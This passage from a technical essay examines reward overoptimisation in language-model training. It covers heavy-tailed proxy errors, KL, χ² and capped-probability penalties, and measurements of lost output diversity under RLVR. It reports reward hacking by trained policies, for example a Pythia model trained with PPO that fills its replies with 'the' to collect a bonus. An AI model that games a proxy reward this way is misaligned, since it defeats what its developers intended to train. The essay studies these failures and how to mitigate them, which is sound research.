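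Independence matters more, and it probably fails in practice. Kwa and colleagues give an example with light tails in which V is a standard normal variable. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. It averages zero for every value of V, yet selecting for a high reward mostly selects large errors, which only occur when V is ordinary. However high the reward, the true value then averages at most about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the ordinary values the selection still favours the highest.)

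They suspect that this kind of dependence explains the 2022 curves. If errors had been light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold score should have kept rising. It fell, so the outputs that the proxy overrated most were probably worse than average, like D in the four-output example.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling, which has 7 billion parameters. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, which is a more realistic reference. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

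Random sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its probability under Llama was about e^{−1340}. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of KL. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, where a policy can get a huge reward with almost no KL.

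The evidence is reassuring but limited. A light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The authors also expect heavy tails to be more likely when rewards come from open-ended real-world outcomes, such as trading profits.

Even with a heavy tail, training may never find the dangerous policies, because the objective doesn't favour them in particular and training can only reinforce outputs that it samples. In the example, a run of a million samples from the reference has a 1% chance of including a reward above 10,000. A reader of the forum post added that if such rewards appeared and were large enough to change the policy, developers could easily spot them as outliers. The authors accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in their claim about detection.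 They are concerned about future training methods that might find such outputs without sampling them first, or might hide them.

A policy can also reach an extreme reward gradually. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with PPO on a reward that included an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", while a controller adjusted β to aim for a KL of 0.5. The policy first used "the" a little more often, then eventually filled its replies with it as the reward passed one billion. These replies look nothing like the reference's, so the run probably didn't produce the low-KL policy described in the theorem, which would be hard to tell apart from the reference. The run shows only that a controller with a modest KL target doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking.

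### Bounded rewards and capped probabilities

The simplest defence against heavy tails is to limit the reward. A checker that gives 0 or 1 can't have a heavy tail, and neither can a reward model whose scores are clipped. The limit has to apply to each reward before averaging, because if only the average is clipped, a policy could still raise it to the limit with a few enormous scores. Clipping can also remove information. For example, a trading system could receive the same clipped reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. A bounded reward also doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation, since D's false score of 1.0 is within the bounds.

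Another option is to cap how many times more likely the policy can make any output than the reference model does. The forum post recommends this for heavy-tailed errors and compares it to quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of a reference distribution's outputs. With a cap of 10, the chance of a reward above 10,000 in the earlier example can't exceed 10⁻⁷, however much raising that chance would increase the expected reward.

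A cap of 2 works well in the four-output example. The highest-scoring policy within the cap gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Its KL is log 2 = 0.69, the same as for the target at β = 0.2, and its average reward is nearly the same (0.85 against 0.86). But its true value is 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the target, because the cap stops the policy from making the faulty output much more common. The cap helps less when the proxy overrates an output that the reference already produces often.

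Quantilizing means conditioning on a score above some threshold. A moderate threshold can help, but heavy tails remain a problem if the threshold is raised indefinitely. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of outputs above the threshold returns to the reference's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

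Best-of-n sampling behaved similarly in their simulations. In all but the most extreme case, the true value varied twice as much as the error. With normal errors, the true value of the chosen sample kept rising up to n = 65,536. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked at around n = 100 to 1,000 and then declined. With the most extreme error distribution, selection never helped.

### Penalising visited states

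Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose two changes to the penalty. The first replaces KL with the χ² divergence, the average under the policy of π(x)/π₀(x) − 1. KL grows with the logarithm of this ratio, so χ² penalises an output much more heavily for becoming far likelier than it was under the reference. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL fell from 0.01 to 0.00015 as the threshold rose from 10,000 to one million, but χ² is about 100 at both. (A reward with infinite variance, like this one, can still get around χ² by combining many thresholds.)

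With χ², a correlation between proxy and true value is enough for a guarantee. If c is their correlation under the reference and each gain is measured in standard deviations under the reference, then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{c}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

For the capped policy above, c is 0.87 and χ² is 1, so its true value is guaranteed to be at least 0.61, and is actually 0.75. However, developers rarely know c, because measuring it requires true values.

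The second change matters for systems that take many actions in a row, because small changes in each action can add up to a very different situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference's actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences from the reference in how often the policy visits each state, or each combination of state and action.

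They trained policies on faulty proxies in several simulations and measured the true reward. The table shows medians over five runs with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
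| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |

On glucose control, the usual KL penalty on actions prevented disaster but didn't improve on the reference, whereas penalties on states and actions did improve on it. What was penalised mattered more there than whether the penalty used KL or χ². A state penalty that uses KL is still vulnerable to heavy tails.

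For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalties on states and actions are the same. In that test, the true reward was 16.37 for the reference model, 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The difference between KL and χ² is smaller than the spread between KL runs. The large gap between KL and no penalty doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because the unpenalised run might have matched KL if it had been stopped early.

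### Correcting the reward as the policy moves

All these penalties limit the faulty proxy's influence, but developers can also address its errors directly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking and describes combining several reward models as a practical way to reduce it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a proxy is more reliable for some replies than for others. The most damaging errors reverse the sign of a reply's advantage, so that training reinforces a reply it should discourage. The paper's method reweights replies by how robust that sign is.

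Collecting new comparisons from the current policy addresses what Gao and colleagues consider the most important cause, the policy's movement away from the outputs the proxy learned from. They estimate the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If a run covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by an extra b·d·log k, or about 1.4 times b·d for four rounds. The estimate assumes that distances add up across rounds and that each new reward model is as good as the first. It must fail for very large k, because the curve doesn't hold for very short distances.

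## How much of the loss in real language models comes from reward maximisation?

Reward training is usually the last of several stages, and a model can lose diversity before it receives any reward. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce example answers. This minimises the forward KL from the examples to the model, so a model that learns perfectly is exactly as varied as its examples. Dierking and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on one side of everyday value questions favoured that side on nearly all held-out questions after only a small part of their first pass through the data.

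### One model family, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues measured where Olmo 3 models lose diversity during training. The developers of this open model family released a checkpoint after every training stage. The study compared 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from summaries and maths to stories and contested questions. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 outputs and measured their diversity in four ways: a length-corrected version of distinct-n, the average distance between sentence embeddings, a test of whether outputs imply or contradict each other, and the Vendi score. The figures for each stage below use embedding distance.

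All the checkpoints descend from one base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and were fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two other models. The Instruct models answer directly and were fine-tuned on data from a wider range of sources. Both lines were then trained with DPO, followed by RLVR with a variant of GRPO. Six further models, called RL-Zero, were trained with RLVR directly from the base model.

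| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks. The Instruct line lost a net 38 points. Its fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62, and training on broader data restored 24.

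The share of the loss caused by reward maximisation depends on whether we count DPO, which trains no separate reward model but is derived from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF. In the Instruct line, DPO and RLVR together account for 28 of the 66 points lost, or 42%, while RLVR alone accounts for 8%. In the Think line, DPO reduced diversity by 4 points and RLVR increased it by 4, so together they caused no net loss.

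These shares also depend on the order of the stages, since a late stage can remove only the diversity that earlier stages left. Before RLVR, the Instruct model had 39% of the base model's diversity, so the 5 points it then lost were about an eighth of that. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the Instruct model lost 37 points during RLVR, nearly half of what it had before that stage.

The RL-Zero models avoid the problem of order, but most of them changed very little, and those would naturally keep their diversity. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

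One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, did change a lot. Its single-attempt score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. The diversity of all its outputs rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439, while the diversity of its correct outputs fell from 0.123 to 0.071. The comparison of correct outputs is weak because the base model solved so few of the problems.

RLVR ran without a KL penalty in every line of the experiment, so the results can't show whether a penalty would have helped. They also come from only one model family at one size. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning traces before measuring diversity, so RLVR may have made the Think models' reasoning more uniform without affecting these figures. Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment showed that training against a learned reward model can reduce diversity more at the last stage than RLVR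 did here.

Karouzos and colleagues switched off written reasoning in the Think models to test whether it was itself making answers more alike. They report that diversity recovered on no task, but in their figures the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts and from 0.091 to 0.220 on summaries of one set of news articles. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the extra variety probably came from errors. Diversity did not really recover on maths, code or contested questions, which suggests that the narrowing on those tasks is in the model's weights.

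### Fewer errors or fewer answers?

A model's outputs can become less diverse because it makes fewer kinds of mistakes. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with a checker, once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones. The last column of the table shows the drop in diversity among correct outputs divided by the drop among all outputs, using their figures for the base model and the final Instruct model.

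| Task | All outputs | Correct outputs | Share of the loss found among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
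| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval came from wrong programs, while nearly all the loss on IFEval was real narrowing. The paper's text gives somewhat lower shares of real narrowing for IFEval (83%) and maths (57% to 64%). Its figure of 38% for MBPP appears to be the share due to removing errors.

The split is only approximate because the base model solves fewer problems, so its correct outputs come from a smaller set of them. Embeddings trained on ordinary prose are also a crude way to compare programs, but comparing syntax trees gives the same contrast between the two programming tasks. Among correct programs, structural diversity fell from 0.927 to 0.693 on MBPP and stayed at 0.59 on HumanEval.

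A model's correct answers are samples from its filtered model, so these figures also show whether RLVR narrowed the correct answers more than filtering alone would. It hardly did for the RL-Zero model trained on maths. Diversity among correct answers was 0.124 on GSM8K, compared with 0.135 for the base model, and the two models were equal on algebra.

For the Instruct model, RLVR cut the diversity of correct GSM8K answers from 0.137 to 0.074. Filtering the reference model's answers for correctness would have kept it at 0.137, so the loss came from training, not from a lack of diversity in the reference model. On the other five tasks, RLVR changed the diversity of correct answers by 0.01 or less.

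Losing variety among correct answers makes voting over several samples less useful. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the final Think model's by only 0.4, mostly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. Algebra allows a fairer comparison, between two models that were each right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model trained on maths had about twice the correct-answer diversity of the Think model without its reasoning, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

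### Does reward training reduce what a model can solve?

The Olmo results suggest that RLVR does limited harm to the variety of answers. Other researchers have studied whether it reduces the number of problems a model can solve with many attempts. The debate began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on maths, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

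Their most detailed experiment followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model through GRPO training with no KL penalty.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

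Coverage fell even on the training problems, and the filtered model would have avoided this loss too. The decline was also gradual. In a comparison of six algorithms, three of them (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems while raising pass@1 from 10% to 27–28%.

Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This was presumably because the penalty changed how training proceeded, since such a small β hardly affects the target distribution. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 improved coverage slightly, but it stayed below the base model's.

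Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems within 1,024 attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. They also report that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems.

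One objection, raised in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), is that a model with many attempts may guess the right answer by luck when there are few possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A base model that spreads its guesses more widely gains more from this. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. They found that the base model had a valid solution to five of six problems, and the trained model to four of six. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

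Pass@k and semantic diversity can also move in opposite directions, because fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers can enable a model to solve new problems while leaving it with fewer ways to solve each one. Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k they tested. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct line raised pass@16 on geometry from 50% to 61% but reduced answer diversity.

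### Why coverage falls when training continues

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that most updates go to problems where better coverage is no longer possible. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Raising its success rate from 50% to 90% has no noticeable effect on pass@256, but the updates still concentrate probability on the solutions that training happens to sample.

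They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 passes through its data, again with no KL penalty. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts. Stopping after five passes preserved much of the coverage that the full run lost.

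Chen and colleagues go too far in treating a problem as settled after one success in eight attempts. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% passes that test about 4% of the time, yet its pass@256 is only 72%. Still, their experiments support the main point, because pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when they updated the model only on problems with no successes.

This result seems to conflict with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which argues that standard RLVR has nothing to learn from problems with no correct samples. The results differ because Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average, so the model learned to avoid the wrong answers it had tried, and their probability moved to other answers. GRPO subtracts the average, so if all eight samples get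 the same reward, each one becomes zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others were no longer solved, so the overall decline hid the gains. Some of these changes are due to chance, as in the Lean experiment.

The paper's own method gives more weight to problems with few successes. On one olympiad benchmark, it matched the base model's pass@256 of 78.5% and raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1%. GRPO reached a pass@1 of 39.6%, so preserving coverage meant giving up a modest 2.5 percentage points.

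### Larger models and late collapse

Results on somewhat larger models are mixed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on maths. Training usually lowered coverage at 1,024 attempts on maths benchmarks. But on the BoxNet task, it raised the Qwen model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

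The study also counted reasoning strategies on 240 questions, with 16 answers per model. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new to the base model, since a strategy it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. On some questions the change was large. For example, all 16 base answers to one programming question compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

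These results make a general rule in either direction hard to accept. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* argues that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base distribution contains. In one sense this is always true, because a language model gives every text some probability. In practice, it matters whether training makes a useful solution common enough to sample. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the opposing view that models can find new solutions if the tasks are unfamiliar and training lasts long enough.

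Longer training can also reduce accuracy. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) saw accuracy improve for a while and then drop abruptly in Qwen and Phi models. This happened with three RLVR algorithms, and also when they added a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty to GRPO. They attribute the drop to the loss of distinct reasoning strategies, and prove that a fixed penalty can't prevent concentration on one strategy when the difference in reward is large compared with β.

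A small β can favour a single strategy even when a checker gives all correct answers the same reward, because strategies can differ in how often they succeed. Suppose two strategies are equally likely under the reference and lead to correct answers 90% and 80% of the time. The filtered model uses them in a ratio of 9 to 8. If the model can choose a strategy but can't improve how well it carries it out, the optimal ratio is exp(0.1/β), which is about 7 to 1 at β = 0.05 and more than 10^43 to 1 at β = 0.001.

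### Models that give each other's answers

The studies above compare a model with its own earlier versions, but users may also notice that different models give similar answers. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), for the finding that aligned models (those trained to be helpful and safe) are highly homogeneous across many families and sizes. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes two forms of this homogeneity: one model's answers to an open-ended prompt resemble each other, and they also resemble other models' answers.

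Reward maximisation alone can't easily explain why different models give similar answers, because it could just as well drive them to different ones. On problems with many valid solutions, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that two models had each settled on its own solutions. Similarity between models suggests a shared cause, such as the same text from the web, fine-tuning examples written by the same few models, or reward models that favour similar answers. These possible causes are hard to separate in released models.

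West and Potts (2025) state their result in their title, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. This is consistent with the result of the 1-or-2 task, where reward training turned a biased choice into a nearly constant one. However, like most comparisons of base and aligned models, theirs covers all the stages of training at once, so it can't show which stage caused the decline.

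Whether base models seem more creative also depends on whether the judge sees one story or several from each model. In Olmo 3, the base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to 6.9 effective stories, and the final Think and Instruct models' to 2.6. But GPT-4.1 mini preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time when it compared single stories, which don't show how similar a model's stories are to each other.

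### What a KL penalty can still preserve

The reference model in RLHF has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty keeps the trained model close to a distribution that may already be narrow. Suppose fine-tuning on a teacher's answers has changed the probabilities of A, B, C and D in the four-output example to 0.02, 0.90, 0.06 and 0.02. With the checker's rewards, the target at any β makes B 45 times as likely as D, instead of 6 times. The filtered model has 1.4 effective answers instead of 2.5, and the chance that twenty samples from it include D falls from 88% to 34%.

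In Olmo 3's Instruct line, a KL penalty that perfectly preserved diversity in the final stage would have saved 5 of the 66 points lost. It would have helped much more on GSM8K, where that stage caused most of the loss. In the Think line, a strong penalty might have prevented the small recovery in diversity during RLVR, because it keeps a model close to its reference even when the reference has little diversity.

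Developers could use the base model as the reference instead, even if training starts from the fine-tuned one. In the example, this restores the 6:3:1 ratios among correct answers in the target, but also the base model's errors unless β is small. At β = 1, the worthless output A gets 27% of the target's probability with the base model as the reference and less than 1% with the fine-tuned one. The problem is worse for open-ended writing, where no checker can remove everything that makes a base model's replies poor. The policy would also start far from its reference, which makes the KL penalty harder to estimate.

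Broader fine-tuning data raises the limit more directly, and Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing examples from more sources. The Instruct line regained 24 points, which suggests that this can work. But DPO and RLVR then removed 28 points, leaving the line with slightly less diversity than the Think line. The diversity gained from broader data may therefore need a later stage that preserves it, and a KL penalty could be most useful there.

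Reward training can also make a model's answers more varied than they were before training, if the reward favours variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* presents MoDA, a method that gives the model numbered roles and rewards each role for differing from the others if its answer is good enough. The objective still includes a KL penalty. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave 18 different shades, and the trained model gave 40. This variety depends on prompting the model with different role numbers, so a user who asks without a role number gets the model's standard behaviour.
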